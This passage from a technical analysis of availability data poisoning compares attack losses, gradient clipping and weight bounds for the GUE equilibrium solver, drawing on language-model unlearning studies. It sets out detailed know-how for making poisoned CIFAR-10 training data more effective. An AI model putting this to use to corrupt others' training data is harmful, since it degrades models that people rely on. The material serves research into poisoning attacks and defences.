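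Yin and colleagues found that pure ascent fails very quickly. In one run on a one-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the loss on the retained data rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. Guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8, so the model had become extremely confident in wrong answers.

Their results for the gradient difference method were more mixed. They compared the probability of the correct token with that of the most likely alternative at the most uncertain point of each answer. After unlearning, the correct token was typically about ten times less likely than the alternative in the one-billion-weight model and about five times less likely in the three-billion-weight model, and neither model had diverged. In the eight-billion-weight model, it was about 226 times less likely, and the model had lost most of its general knowledge.

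A descent term can therefore limit the ascent, but not reliably. Limiting it may be harder in the poisoning game. The clean and poisoned images have the same labels and differ by at most 8/255 in any colour value, so weights that raise the loss on one set will often raise it on the other.

### A large attack gradient in the equilibrium solver

The solver sets its multiplier λ so that each step should narrow the gap, which is how much further training could still lower the classifier's loss on the poisoned images. In the earlier example with two classifier weights and one generator parameter, the gap gradient was (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the attack gradient was (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Now suppose the attack gradient is 100 times longer, (−60, 80, 0). This factor is realistic because Liu and colleagues measured a difference of about two orders of magnitude between cross-entropy and their bounded loss.

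The inner product of the two gradients is −48, so λ = 1.5 + 48 = 49.5. Adding 49.5 times the gap gradient to the attack gradient gives the direction (−20.4, 80, 29.7).

| | Original example | Attack gradient 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier λ | 1.98 | 49.5 |
| Update direction | (0.984, 0.8, 1.188) | (−20.4, 80, 29.7) |
| Length of a step with step size 0.1 | 0.17 | 8.8 |
| Predicted fall in the gap | 0.15 | 0.15 |

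The new direction still satisfies the constraint exactly, since its inner product with the gap gradient is −16.32 + 17.82 = 1.5. The predicted fall in the gap is the same as before, but this prediction is based on a constant slope, which is accurate only for short steps.

Suppose the gap curves upwards with a second derivative of 1 in every direction. A step of length s then adds s²/2 to the gap on top of the predicted change. In the original example this adds only 0.015, so the gap still falls by about 0.135. The longer step adds about 38.5, far more than the predicted fall of 0.15. The step size would have to be below 0.0004, instead of 0.1, for the gap to narrow. In the original example, anything below about 0.99 would have worked. The safe step size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the attack gradient's length, so a setting that works early in a run can fail badly later.

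The attack gradient also updates the generator's parameter λ, which now moves by 2.97 in one step instead of 0.119. Jumps this large can push the generator's raw outputs far into the flat part of the tanh function, where later steps can barely change the noise.

If the attack gradient is (60, 80, 0) instead, λ is zero and the generator does not move. The sign of the first entry can change from one batch to the next, so with a very large attack gradient the generator may alternate between not moving and moving much too far, neither of which helps it find good noise.

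The classifier's weights take the long step directly. If the step makes them larger, ∂z/∂θ usually grows too, which makes the next attack gradient even larger. The gap gradient can also grow when the classifier starts to do badly on the poisoned images, and it then pushes the weights harder in the opposite direction. But with steps this long, a correction can overshoot as easily as the original step did.

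### The defender's own search

Adversarial training also maximises cross-entropy, and the push p − e_y does not fade there either. It does no harm because the defender's search changes the image and leaves the weights alone. The image gradient is

∇_x L_ce = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ · (p − e_y)

With fixed weights, the factor ∂z/∂x cannot build up over successive steps as ∂z/∂θ does. It can vary between images, but only images inside a small box matter, and the loss on that box has a finite maximum. With a defence radius of 4/255, no colour value moves by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full amount, the image moves a Euclidean distance of only 0.87.

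The sign function in PGD also protects against large gradients, because a gradient 100 times longer produces the same step. In the solver, that factor of 100 made the step about 50 times longer. The sign function also helps with weak gradients, which occur when the network is very sure of the correct answer. In that case p − e_y is close to zero, so steps proportional to the gradient would hardly move the image.

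The same reasoning applies to GUE-AT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in its TRADES loss has no upper limit in general, but GUE-AT again maximises it over a small box with the weights fixed.

After each PGD search, the defender changes the weights to lower the loss it found, so the gradients shrink as training succeeds. But in GUE-AT, the attack gradient also changes these weights. If it makes the output layer ten times larger, all the logits become about ten times larger, and a change of 4/255 to the image can shift them about ten times as far. PGD can then find much higher losses within the same limit on image changes, and the gradients of the training loss grow with them.

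## Bounded loss functions for the poisoner

A poisoner who wants stable gradients can replace cross-entropy as the attack loss without changing the rest of the game. In GUE, Liu and colleagues use a surrogate loss that is bounded above and call it equivalent to cross-entropy for solving the game. The bound is easy to prove, but the equivalence holds in only one direction. Stability depends less on the bound than on how the gradient behaves near it.

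### The surrogate loss in GUE

Liu and colleagues compute the cross-entropy that a prediction would have if each wrong label k were the true one, take the largest of these values and put a minus sign in front:

L_sur = −max over k ≠ y of (−ln p_k)

The wrong label with the largest cross-entropy is the one with the smallest probability, so this is the same as

L_sur = ln p_min

where p_min is the smallest probability that the model gives to any wrong class. A poisoner who maximises L_sur tries to raise the least likely wrong class.

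Liu and colleagues state two properties of this loss without proof. Both follow from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Each of the K − 1 wrong classes has a probability of at least p_min, so

(K − 1) · p_min ≤ 1 − p_y ≤ 1

Dividing by K − 1 and taking logarithms gives the upper limit:

L_sur ≤ −ln(K − 1)

For ten classes, the upper bound is −2.197, which a model would reach only by giving the correct class a probability of exactly zero and each wrong class 1/9. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a network can approach the bound but never reach it.

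The same inequality also says that p_y is at most 1 − (K − 1) · p_min. Since p_min equals exp(L_sur), this gives a lower limit on cross-entropy:

L_ce ≥ −ln(1 − (K − 1) · exp(L_sur))

The two sides are equal when all the wrong classes are equally likely. For example, if a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 0.1, both sides are 2.303.

| Smallest wrong-class probability | L_sur | Highest possible p_y | Lowest possible cross-entropy |
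|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.605 | 0.91 | 0.094 |
| 0.05 | −2.996 | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.11 | −2.207 | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| 0.111 | −2.198 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

If L_sur is above −2.303, every wrong class has a probability above 0.1 and the correct class has less than 0.1, so the model must misclassify the image. But most of the poisoner's reward comes from making the model unsure. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9991 and each wrong class 0.0001 has an L_sur of −9.21. Reducing this model to a uniform guess raises L_sur by 6.91, to −2.303. Going from there to certain error adds only another 0.105, which brings L_sur to its maximum.

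L_sur is continuous, so the existence theorem covers it, with or without adversarial training by the defender.

### Where the surrogate and cross-entropy disagree

If L_sur approaches its upper bound, cross-entropy goes to infinity. But cross-entropy can also go to infinity when L_sur does not approach its upper bound, as three possible predictions for a photograph of a cat show.

| Prediction | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight | Cross-entropy | L_sur |
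|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure but correct | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −3.00 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 4.61 | −5.30 |
| Spread over the wrong classes | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4.61 | −2.21 |

The last two predictions have the same cross-entropy but very different values of L_sur. The unsure prediction is correct, yet it has a higher L_sur than the confident mistake. A poisoner who maximises L_sur would therefore prefer the unsure, correct prediction to the confident prediction that the cat is a dog.

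A step along the gradient of L_sur can even lower cross-entropy. Suppose the poisoner could directly move the logits of the confident, wrong prediction by one step of size 1 along this gradient. The step would raise one of the eight unlikely classes and lower "dog". The probability of "dog" would fall to 0.86 and that of "cat" would rise from 0.01 to 0.023, so cross-entropy would drop from 4.61 to 3.76. Further steps would eventually lower "cat" again, but only after evening out the wrong classes.

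According to Liu and colleagues, maximising cross-entropy makes the model's confidence in the true label very low, while maximising L_sur also makes its confidence in the other labels uniform. Accuracy does not depend on this uniformity. It may also be hard to achieve, because a clean picture of a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck, and L_sur approaches its upper bound only if the model assigns both labels the same probability.

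### Why the surrogate settles

If k is the least likely wrong class, the gradient of L_sur with respect to the logits is

∇_z L_sur = e_k − p

where e_k has a 1 for class k and zeros elsewhere. The correct logit gets a downward push of size p_y. With cross-entropy, the push is 1 − p_y. The surrogate therefore pushes the correct logit hardest on images that the model still gets right, and this push fades as the model goes wrong.

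The gradient for class k does not shrink toward zero. At the ceiling for ten classes, the gradient has an entry of 8/9 for class k, −1/9 for each of the other eight wrong classes and 0 for the correct class, which gives it a length of √(8/9), or about 0.94. The loss has a kink where the wrong classes tie, so its slope changes abruptly there, just as the slope of the absolute value of x jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

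What makes the loss settle is that the pushes cancel. Once a step has raised class k, some other wrong class is the least likely, and the next step raises that one. Averaged over nine tied classes, the push is

p_y · (1/9 for each wrong class, −1 for the correct class)

For the same prediction, cross-entropy gives the same list of numbers multiplied by 1 − p_y, so the direction is the same. As p_y approaches 0, this factor grows to 1, while the other loss's factor shrinks to 0.

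This changes how fast the logits move apart. Let g be the gap between the tied wrong logits and the correct logit, so that p_y = 1/(1 + 9e^g). If gradient ascent acts directly on the logits, then

with cross-entropy: dg/dt = (10/9) · (1 − p_y)

with L_sur: dg/dt = (10/9) · p_y

where t is again the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size. The table starts from a uniform prediction, where the gap is zero.

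| t | Gap with cross-entropy | Gap with L_sur | p_y with L_sur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 111 | 2.57 | 0.0084 |
| 1,000 | 1,111 | 4.82 | 0.0009 |

With cross-entropy, the gap grows in proportion to t. With L_sur, it grows only like the logarithm of t, so each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to the gap. The logits still don't converge, but they soon almost stop changing.

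Adding layers does not undo this. In the three-layer toy model, weights of 2 give a logit of 8, and a constant push gives a gradient of 4 on each weight. With two classes, the correct logit at zero, and a push of p_y, the gradient is 4/(1 + e^8), or about 0.001. The push shrinks exponentially with the logit, much faster than the factor from the other layers can grow. With only two classes, maximising L_sur is the same as ordinary training on the flipped label.

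With finite step sizes, the cancelling is imperfect, and the wrong logits keep jumping by an amount that depends on the step size. Images in a batch often have different least likely classes, which helps reduce the jumps. A poisoner could remove the kink by averaging ln p_k over the wrong classes instead of taking the minimum. This average has the same ceiling, and its gradient vanishes there.

L_sur is also easier than cross-entropy to maximise over the last layer's weights when the earlier layers are fixed. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising −L_sur, which is a convex problem that gradient methods handle well. This function is convex because it is the largest of several ordinary cross-entropies, each convex in the logits, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

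The convergence proof for BOME, however, does not cover L_sur. It assumes that the quantity the poisoner minimises, here −L_sur, stays below a fixed number for all weights. But L_sur goes to minus infinity as the model's probability for even one wrong class approaches zero, so −L_sur has no upper limit. This does little harm in practice, because the algorithm moves away from such predictions, but Liu and colleagues claim more than the theorem provides when they write that only their loss guarantees convergence.

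### Reverse cross-entropy

A simpler bounded loss was already in use for poisoning. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, use reverse cross-entropy, −ln(1 − p_y), which is low when the model gives the correct class little probability. Minimising it is the same as maximising ln(1 − p_y), which has a ceiling of zero. The gradient of this attack loss is

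∇_z ln(1 − p_y) = p_y/(1 − p_y) · (p − e_y)

The gradient of reverse cross-entropy points in the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy and differs only in size. It is 99 times as large when p_y is 0.99 and about 0.001 times as large when p_y is 0.001.

On any single image, ln(1 − p_y) rises whenever cross-entropy rises, so the two rank all predictions in the same order. Reverse cross-entropy is therefore better described as "equivalent" than L_sur is, because it does not depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong classes. The rankings can still differ when the losses are averaged over many images, because ln(1 − p_y) barely rises when a bad mistake gets worse.

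Fowl and colleagues do not follow this loss with a changing classifier, as GUE does. They first train a network on clean data, then compute the gradient of reverse cross-entropy on the clean images with respect to the network's weights. This is the direction in which the weights would have to move for the network to start failing. Finally, they look for noise that makes the ordinary training gradient on the poisoned images point the same way, by minimising

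1 − cosine of the angle between the two gradients

The attack takes 240 steps from each of eight random starting points and keeps the best result. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached 36.83% accuracy, compared with 93.16% on clean data. Even with cross-entropy, nothing could have exploded here, because the weights stay fixed and the cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. The reversed loss probably helps by improving the gradient's direction, since the few images the network already misclassifies would dominate the average cross-entropy gradient.

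In *CE-U*, Yang (2025) arrived at the same update for making language models forget. Yang sets the correct token's logit to minus infinity, applies softmax, and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities. This target divides the correct token's probability among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. The loss equals reverse cross-entropy plus the entropy of the target. Because Yang treats the target as a constant when differentiating, the logit gradient is identical to that of reverse cross-entropy.

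### Margins, hinges and entropy

Pan and colleagues also modify cross-entropy, for a setting where several parties train a shared model and one of them asks to have its data removed. Their loss is −ln(1 − p_y/2), which lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693). Dividing by two weakens the gradient on images that the model classifies confidently. At p_y = 0.99, the gradient on the correct logit is only 0.0098, compared with 0.99 for reverse cross-entropy, and it peaks at about 0.17 when p_y is 0.59. They chose a weak gradient deliberately, because a trained model has small gradients on the other parties' data and a large gradient from the departing party would overwhelm them. A poisoner who uses this loss makes slow progress at first on confidently classified images, which are the ones the poisoner most needs to work on.

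The margin (the largest wrong logit minus the correct one), also known as the Carlini–Wagner loss, has no upper bound, and its gradient has length √2 unless there is a tie. Liu and colleagues remark that the game with this loss has an equilibrium at which the defender's accuracy is as low as possible. Their detailed proof uses the 0–1 accuracy loss instead, and a higher average margin does not always mean lower accuracy. If one image in ten has a margin of 100 and the rest have −1, the average margin is 9.1 and accuracy is 90%. If all ten have a margin of 1, the average is 1 but accuracy is zero. The accuracy loss avoids this problem, but its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient methods cannot optimize it.

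Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, bound the margin by computing it from probabilities. Their inverted hinge loss is

1 + p_y − p*

where p* is the probability of the most likely wrong class. It lies between 0 and 2, and the model minimises it. The push on the correct logit is p_y · (1 − p_y + p*), which fades with p_y. The push on the favoured wrong class fades only as that class approaches certainty. The best prediction for this loss is therefore full confidence in a single wrong class, the very prediction that L_sur punishes most. Cha and colleagues had a reason for this choice. Gradient ascent on cross-entropy spreads probability over a language model's whole vocabulary, and they wanted the model to replace the unwanted word with its next best guess so that the text stays fluent.

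Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its belief, and is highest, at ln K, for a uniform prediction. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, minimise a clamped version:

max(0, τ · ln K − H(p))

where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction and τ is a fraction, 0.7 in their experiments. Once the entropy exceeds the threshold, the gradient is exactly zero and the algorithm leaves that prediction alone. This is the cleanest stopping rule of all, but it ignores the label. With ten classes, a model that gives the correct class 0.5 and the others 0.056 each has an entropy of 1.79, above the threshold of 1.61. Such a model could classify every image correctly and still have a loss of zero. Uncertainty is a sensible goal for forgetting, but a poisoner needs mistakes.

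One more loss comes from work on predicting how well a model will do on new data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier that agrees with the first on familiar data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. This is close to the task of the classifier inside GUE, which has to fit the noisy images and fail on the clean ones. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that maximising cross-entropy can produce a degenerate classifier whose loss looks excellent although it still agrees almost everywhere. They minimise this instead:

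(1/ln 2) · ln(1 + exp(z_y − average of the wrong logits))

The loss is convex in the logits, and it is at least 1 whenever the model chooses class y. An average of 0.2 therefore guarantees that the model chooses y on at most 20% of the images. In tests, it produced more disagreement than two earlier losses. However, a loss that works well on one half of such a task may not work well on the whole task. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that inconsistent surrogates, whose best solution may not be the best for the true objective, can underestimate how much disagreement is possible. A poisoner using such a loss could likewise underestimate how much damage is possible.

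The table shows each loss as a quantity the poisoner maximises, so some signs are reversed. It also shows the magnitude of each loss's gradient with respect to the correct logit. The values are for ten classes, with all wrong classes equally likely.

| Attack loss | Range | Push at p_y = 0.99 | Push at p_y = 0.001 | Best prediction for the poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 to ∞ | 0.01 | 0.999 | None, p_y keeps falling |
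| L_sur | −∞ to −2.197 | 0.99 | 0.001 | All wrong classes equally likely |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −∞ to 0 | 0.99 | 0.001 | p_y = 0, wrong classes in any proportion |
| Margin | −∞ to ∞ | 1 | 1 | None, the gap keeps growing |
| 0–1 accuracy | −1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | Any mistake |
| Modified cross-entropy (Pan and colleagues) | −0.693 to 0 | 0.0098 | 0.0005 | p_y = 0, wrong classes in any proportion |
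| Inverted hinge | −2 to 0 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | Certainty in one wrong class |
| Clamped entropy, τ = 0.7 | −1.612 to 0 | 0.067 | 0 | Any sufficiently unsure prediction |
| Disagreement logistic (Rosenfeld and Garg) | −∞ to 0 | 1.44 | 0.013 | Correct logit far below the average wrong one |

### A ceiling and a fading push

For stability, the important property is a push that fades near the goal. A ceiling alone does not ensure this, but it does give one guarantee. Under gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, the loss rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. If the loss can rise by at most R in total, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the weights can travel by time t:

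distance ≤ √(R · t)

With R = 7, for instance, the weights move by at most about 26 by t = 100. They cannot become infinite in finite time, unlike the weights in the three-layer toy model with cross-entropy.

The guarantee no longer holds for steps of a realistic size, because a loss with an upper bound can still be very steep. For BLADE, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues prove that the gradient of clamped entropy with respect to the weights is bounded, but only by assuming that the change in the logits is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. This assumption rules out the growth of ∂z/∂θ that makes gradients explode.

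The poisoner's loss does not need an upper limit. For example, ln(1 + L_ce) is unbounded, but its gradient with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient divided by 1 + L_ce, so at a cross-entropy loss of 9 it is a tenth as large. If the poisoner maximised this loss in the calculation above, the gap at t = 1,000 would be about 44 instead of 1,111, and the three-layer model would no longer explode.

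The speed of the fading also matters. Negative preference optimization (NPO), the unlearning loss of Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy by

2 · p_y^β / (p_y^β + p_ref^β)

where p_ref is the probability before unlearning and β is a positive constant. The loss is bounded for every β, but as β approaches zero, its gradient becomes that of plain cross-entropy ascent. With p_ref = 0.9 and p_y = 0.001, the factor is 0.002 for β = 1 and still 0.67 for β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple two-class model, NPO slows the drift of the weights from linear to logarithmic in the number of steps. The theorem requires nearly unrelated inputs, and the constants in it depend on β.

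A fading push has a cost, because an opposing force can stop it early. In GUE, the training loss pushes the correct class up with a strength of λ · (1 − p_y), where λ is the solver's multiplier. Imagine the worst case for the poisoner, a classifier that cannot tell clean images from noisy ones. With L_sur and tied wrong classes, the forces balance where λ · (1 − p_y) = p_y, which gives

p_y = λ/(1 + λ)

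For λ = 0.1, the two forces balance at p_y = 0.09, just low enough for a ten-class model to misclassify the image. For λ = 1.98, the value in the earlier worked example, they balance at 0.66 and the model still classifies the image correctly. Cross-entropy has no such balance point because both forces are proportional to 1 − p_y. Training pushes p_y towards 1 if λ is above 1, and the attack pushes it towards 0 if λ is below 1. Since λ changes from batch to batch, a classifier trained with cross-entropy could swing between these extremes.

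Yin and colleagues found a similar early stop in language models. They tested 14 unlearning methods on three model sizes, and in 41 of the 42 combinations the finished model still favoured the forgotten answers more than a model that had never seen them. They attribute this partly to losses whose gradient on the correct token vanishes as the token's probability approaches zero, a property that L_sur and reverse cross-entropy share. But some of the 14 methods have gradients that do not vanish, so this cannot be the whole explanation. To address the problem, they add a term whose gradient depends on how far the margin is from a chosen target, staying strong until the model reaches the target and fading only beyond it.

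The experiment closest to the poisoning game is an ablation by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, who replaced only the forgetting loss in a two-level solver. The task was to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the text of the Harry Potter books while keeping related knowledge. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the overall score is high only if the model does both.

| Forgetting loss | Overall score | Knowledge retained | Text still memorised |
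|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped entropy | 0.823 | 0.658 | 0.000 |
| Entropy without the clamp | 0.780 | 0.604 | 0.003 |
| Cross-entropy ascent | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Logit margin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.009 | 0.662 | 0.997 |

Cross-entropy ascent and the logit margin, whose gradients never shrink toward zero, destroyed nearly everything the model was supposed to keep. With NPO, the model could still recite almost all of the text it was supposed to forget. Each result comes from a single run with settings chosen for clamped entropy, so NPO might have done better with its own tuning. The results for the two entropy losses differ by only 0.043, which suggests that an exact stopping point adds little when the gradient shrinks on its own.

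## Gradient clipping and other limits on step size

A poisoner can also keep cross-entropy as the attack loss and limit how far each step moves the weights. The simplest way is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that is too long:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length and c is the maximum length allowed. With c = 10, the gradient (−60, 80, 0), which has length 100, becomes (−6, 8, 0). The gradient (−3, 4, 0) has length 5, so it stays the same.

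### Shorter steps in the same direction

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 as a typical clipping threshold and recommends clipping for occasional large gradients. Clipping leaves normal steps unchanged, whereas a lower learning rate would shrink every step. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) notes that clipping has the same effect on any single step as lowering the learning rate. For example, clipping a gradient of length 1,000 to 10 is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 100 for that step.

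When a poisoner maximises cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits does not shrink as the classifier gets worse, so once the weights have grown enough for their gradient to exceed the clipping threshold c, it tends to stay above c. With c = 10 and GUE's step size of 0.01 for the classifier, the attack term can then move the weights by 0.1 at every step, indefinitely. With batches of 128 images, 50 passes through CIFAR-10 take about 19,550 steps, enough to move the weights a distance of 1,955 if every step pointed the same way.

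In the three-layer toy model, the weights become infinite at t = 1 without clipping. Clipping the gradient to length 10 takes effect at about t = 0.58, when each weight has reached 2.4, and each weight then grows at a constant rate of 5.77.

| t | Each weight, no clipping | Each weight, clipped | Wrong logit, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | Infinite | 4.8 | 111 |
| 10 | – | 57 | 183,000 |
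| 100 | – | 576 | 191 million |

Clipping prevents the weights from diverging in finite time, but they still grow without limit. The logit is the product of three weights, so it grows roughly as the cube of time t, and the cross-entropy grows with it. This is faster than the linear divergence that Zhang and colleagues blame for the collapse of language models.

Clipping the average gradient of a batch shrinks every image's contribution by the same factor, so the gradient keeps its direction and its emphasis on images that the classifier already gets wrong.

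Yin and colleagues left pure gradient ascent out of their comparison of unlearning methods because it never converges, but they found that adding a term for the retained data can hold the weights at a stationary point. The gap gradient could do the same in the poisoning game, but only where it opposes the attack. Once the classifier fits every noisy image and misclassifies some clean ones, scaling up its output layer improves both objectives, and clipping slows that growth but doesn't stop it.

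### The ablation in GUE

Liu and colleagues tested clipping by running their equilibrium solver with three attack losses: cross-entropy, cross-entropy with its gradient clipped to a length of 10, and their bounded surrogate L_sur. For each batch, they recorded the length of the attack gradient and the classifier's loss on the poisoned images.

Without clipping, the norm of the cross-entropy gradient was about 100 times that of the L_sur gradient, and it diverged. The poisoned loss settled with L_sur but not with cross-entropy, clipped or unclipped. At an equilibrium, the defender's weights are a near-best response to a fixed poison, so the poisoned loss stays close to its lowest possible value. If the loss keeps moving, the solver has not reached an equilibrium.

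This result doesn't prove that the surrogate is necessary, although Liu and colleagues take it as proof. They tried one threshold and published only training curves, not test accuracy for the resulting poisons, so it is unclear whether the cross-entropy poisons were weaker. A settled loss doesn't show that a poison is strong, since a solver with no attack term would also settle, and a generator might produce harmful noise while the classifier used to train it is still fluctuating. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether the defender in this test trained adversarially, so it is unclear whether the result concerns GUE, GUE-AT or both.

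### Choosing the threshold

The earlier example with two classifier weights and one generator parameter suggests that 10 may have been too high. The gap gradient there was (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the large attack gradient was (−60, 80, 0). The table again uses a step size of 0.1 for all three variables and a gap with a second derivative of 1.

| Treatment of the attack gradient | Multiplier λ | Update direction | Change in the gap |
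|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 49.5 | (−20.4, 80, 29.7) | +38.3 |
| Clipped to 10 | 6.3 | (−0.96, 8, 3.78) | +0.25 |
| Clipped to 1 | 1.98 | (0.984, 0.8, 1.188) | −0.135 |
| Clipped to 10 after computing λ | 49.5 | (33.6, 8, 29.7) | +5.9 |

Clipping to 10 removes most of the overshoot, but the gap still widens. Clipping to 1 narrows the gap. A single failed threshold therefore cannot rule out clipping, although these numbers are invented and don't show that a threshold of 1 would have worked in GUE.

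The order of operations also matters, as the last row shows. If the solver computes λ from the unclipped gradient, λ is much too large for the shortened attack it is meant to offset. Liu and colleagues do not report which order they used.

If the threshold is very low, the attack term has almost no influence, and the classifier inside the solver becomes little more than a network trained on noisy images. The solver may settle, but hardly anything pushes the noise to reduce accuracy on clean images.

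The poisoner could limit the length of one gradient to a fraction of the other's, instead of using a fixed threshold. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for image generators, rescaling the forgetting gradient to about 10% of the length of the gradient that preserves the remaining data. Even if the two point in opposite directions, the forgetting gradient then cancels only about a tenth of the other, so a small enough step always lowers the loss on the remaining data.

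In GUE, the same rule would keep λ between 1.4 and 1.6, because the attack gradient could shift it by at most 0.1 from its base value of 1.5. The attack would also shrink as the gap gradient shrinks, which would let the solver settle. But it could settle on a classifier that fits the noisy images and still does well on clean ones. The unlearning paper acknowledges a similar weakness. Its proof shows that the remaining data is protected, but not that the model forgets anything.

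### Matching directions and ignoring lengths

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) discards the length of the gradient and uses only its direction. The attack is targeted. For example, the attacker may want a model to classify one particular picture of an otter as a dog. The attacker cannot add the otter to the training set with the label "dog", but can alter some real dog pictures so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

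Ideally, the two gradients would be equal throughout training. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because gradient lengths vary so much between stages of training, so they maximise the cosine of the angle between the gradients instead. For small, thin networks, however, they found that matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions could give a stronger attack.

They also prove that ordinary training on the poison can bring the attacker's loss to a stationary point. The proof requires small enough steps and gradients that stay aligned during training, although the attack aligns them only at one fixed set of weights. It also requires the attacker's loss to have a lower limit, even though the attack discards the length of the gradients. When Fowl and colleagues adapted the method to availability poisoning, they used reverse cross-entropy, which cannot fall below zero.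 The negative of the cross-entropy on clean images has no lower limit, so the proof would not cover it.

Fowl and colleagues also tried computing the noise for each image separately, treating the lengths in the cosine's denominator as constants, which turns the objective into an inner product. With 10% of the data available for computing the attack, a network trained on the poison reached 36.42% accuracy, compared with 44.09% when they optimised the noise jointly. The attack evidently did not need the denominator to depend on the noise. Their optimiser uses only the sign of each update, so a constant factor in the gradient makes little difference.

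Ignoring the length of the attack gradient would not make the equilibrium solver as stable as gradient matching, because the solver's classifier keeps changing. Dividing the gradient by its length would make every attack step the same length, as clipping does when the gradient always exceeds the threshold.

### Bounding the weights

Another approach is to limit the weights themselves. Garg and colleagues did this in their unlearning experiments by passing each adapter, the product of two trained matrices A and B, through a bounded function:

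W = W_0 + sin(ω · ABᵀ)

Here W_0 contains the original weights and ω is a constant, set to 100 in the experiments. No entry of the added matrix can exceed 1 in absolute value, however large A and B become.

With two kinds of ordinary adapter, the norms in the feedforward layers grew to 280 and 245 times their initial values within 1,000 iterations. The norms stayed bounded with the sine function, and the updates stabilised after about 300 iterations. The attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, were much less unstable, so Garg and colleagues bounded only the feedforward layers.

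They also compared several functions. In the table, forget quality is the p-value of a test comparing the model with one that never saw the forgotten data. Higher is better for both forget quality and utility. The original model had a utility of 0.52.

| Limit on the adapter | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no upper limit) | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Weights clipped to ±1.5 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
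| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Tanh | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Sine | 0.943 | 0.52 |

The bounded versions, sigmoid, tanh and sine, all preserved far more of the model than ReLU did. Since all three are bounded, the bound cannot explain why sine had much better forget quality than the other two. Garg and colleagues attribute part of sine's advantage to the wider range of weight matrices it can produce. The forget-quality figures are somewhat uncertain. Sine averaged 0.722 over five repeated runs, and another comparison in the same paper reports 0.342 for tanh instead of 0.024.

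Clipping the weights to ±1.5 is the closest of these to the box in Liu and colleagues' existence theorem. To keep every weight between −B and B, the solver would reset any weight outside that range to the nearest limit after each step, as PGD does with colour values. Cross-entropy then has a maximum, and gradient ascent can converge at the edge of the box. Garg and colleagues attribute the mediocre result of weight clipping to gradients that change abruptly at the edge.

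A poisoner could avoid the hard cutoff by writing each weight as B · tanh(v) and training v. Garg and colleagues advise against applying a bounded function to all the weights of a pretrained language model, because it would overwrite what the model has learned. This concern does not apply to GUE, because its classifier does not have to preserve any earlier training.

B is hard to choose because a tight box keeps the gradients small but may also stop the classifier from fitting the poisoned images. In the three-layer toy model, B = 1.5 keeps the wrong logit below 3.4 and the gradient on each weight at or below 2.25. With B = 10, the logit can reach 1,000 and the gradient 100. The real defender usually trains without such a box, so a tightly restricted classifier may be a poor substitute for the network the poisoner wants to harm.

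### Clipping by the defender

A defender can also use clipping, but to limit how much any single training example influences the finished model. Differentially private training does this by clipping each example's gradient and then adding random noise, which can help if only a few examples are poisoned. Suppose one image in 100 has a gradient 50 times as long as each of the others. That gradient makes up about a third of the total length before clipping, and 1% afterward if clipping makes all the gradients equally long.

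In availability poisoning, every image is poisoned, so clipping reduces the influence of all the examples, and there are no clean ones to outweigh the poison. Fowl and colleagues tested clipping with added random noise on CIFAR-10, using a clipping threshold of 0.1. The defended network reached 44.18% accuracy on clean images, compared with 44.82% for the undefended one, so the defence did not help. However, the noise was only a hundredth of the clipping threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger noise.

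Geiping and colleagues found that the noise needed to reduce their targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 15% also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by more than 20%. Such strong noise would be of little use against availability poisoning, because the poisoner's aim is to lower clean accuracy.

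## Test accuracy of models trained on the poisoned data

Researchers usually measure a poison's strength by clean test accuracy, with lower accuracy meaning a stronger poison. They train a network from random weights on the poisoned images, with no attack term in the loss, and count how many unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with every training image altered by up to 8/255. Random guessing would give 10%.

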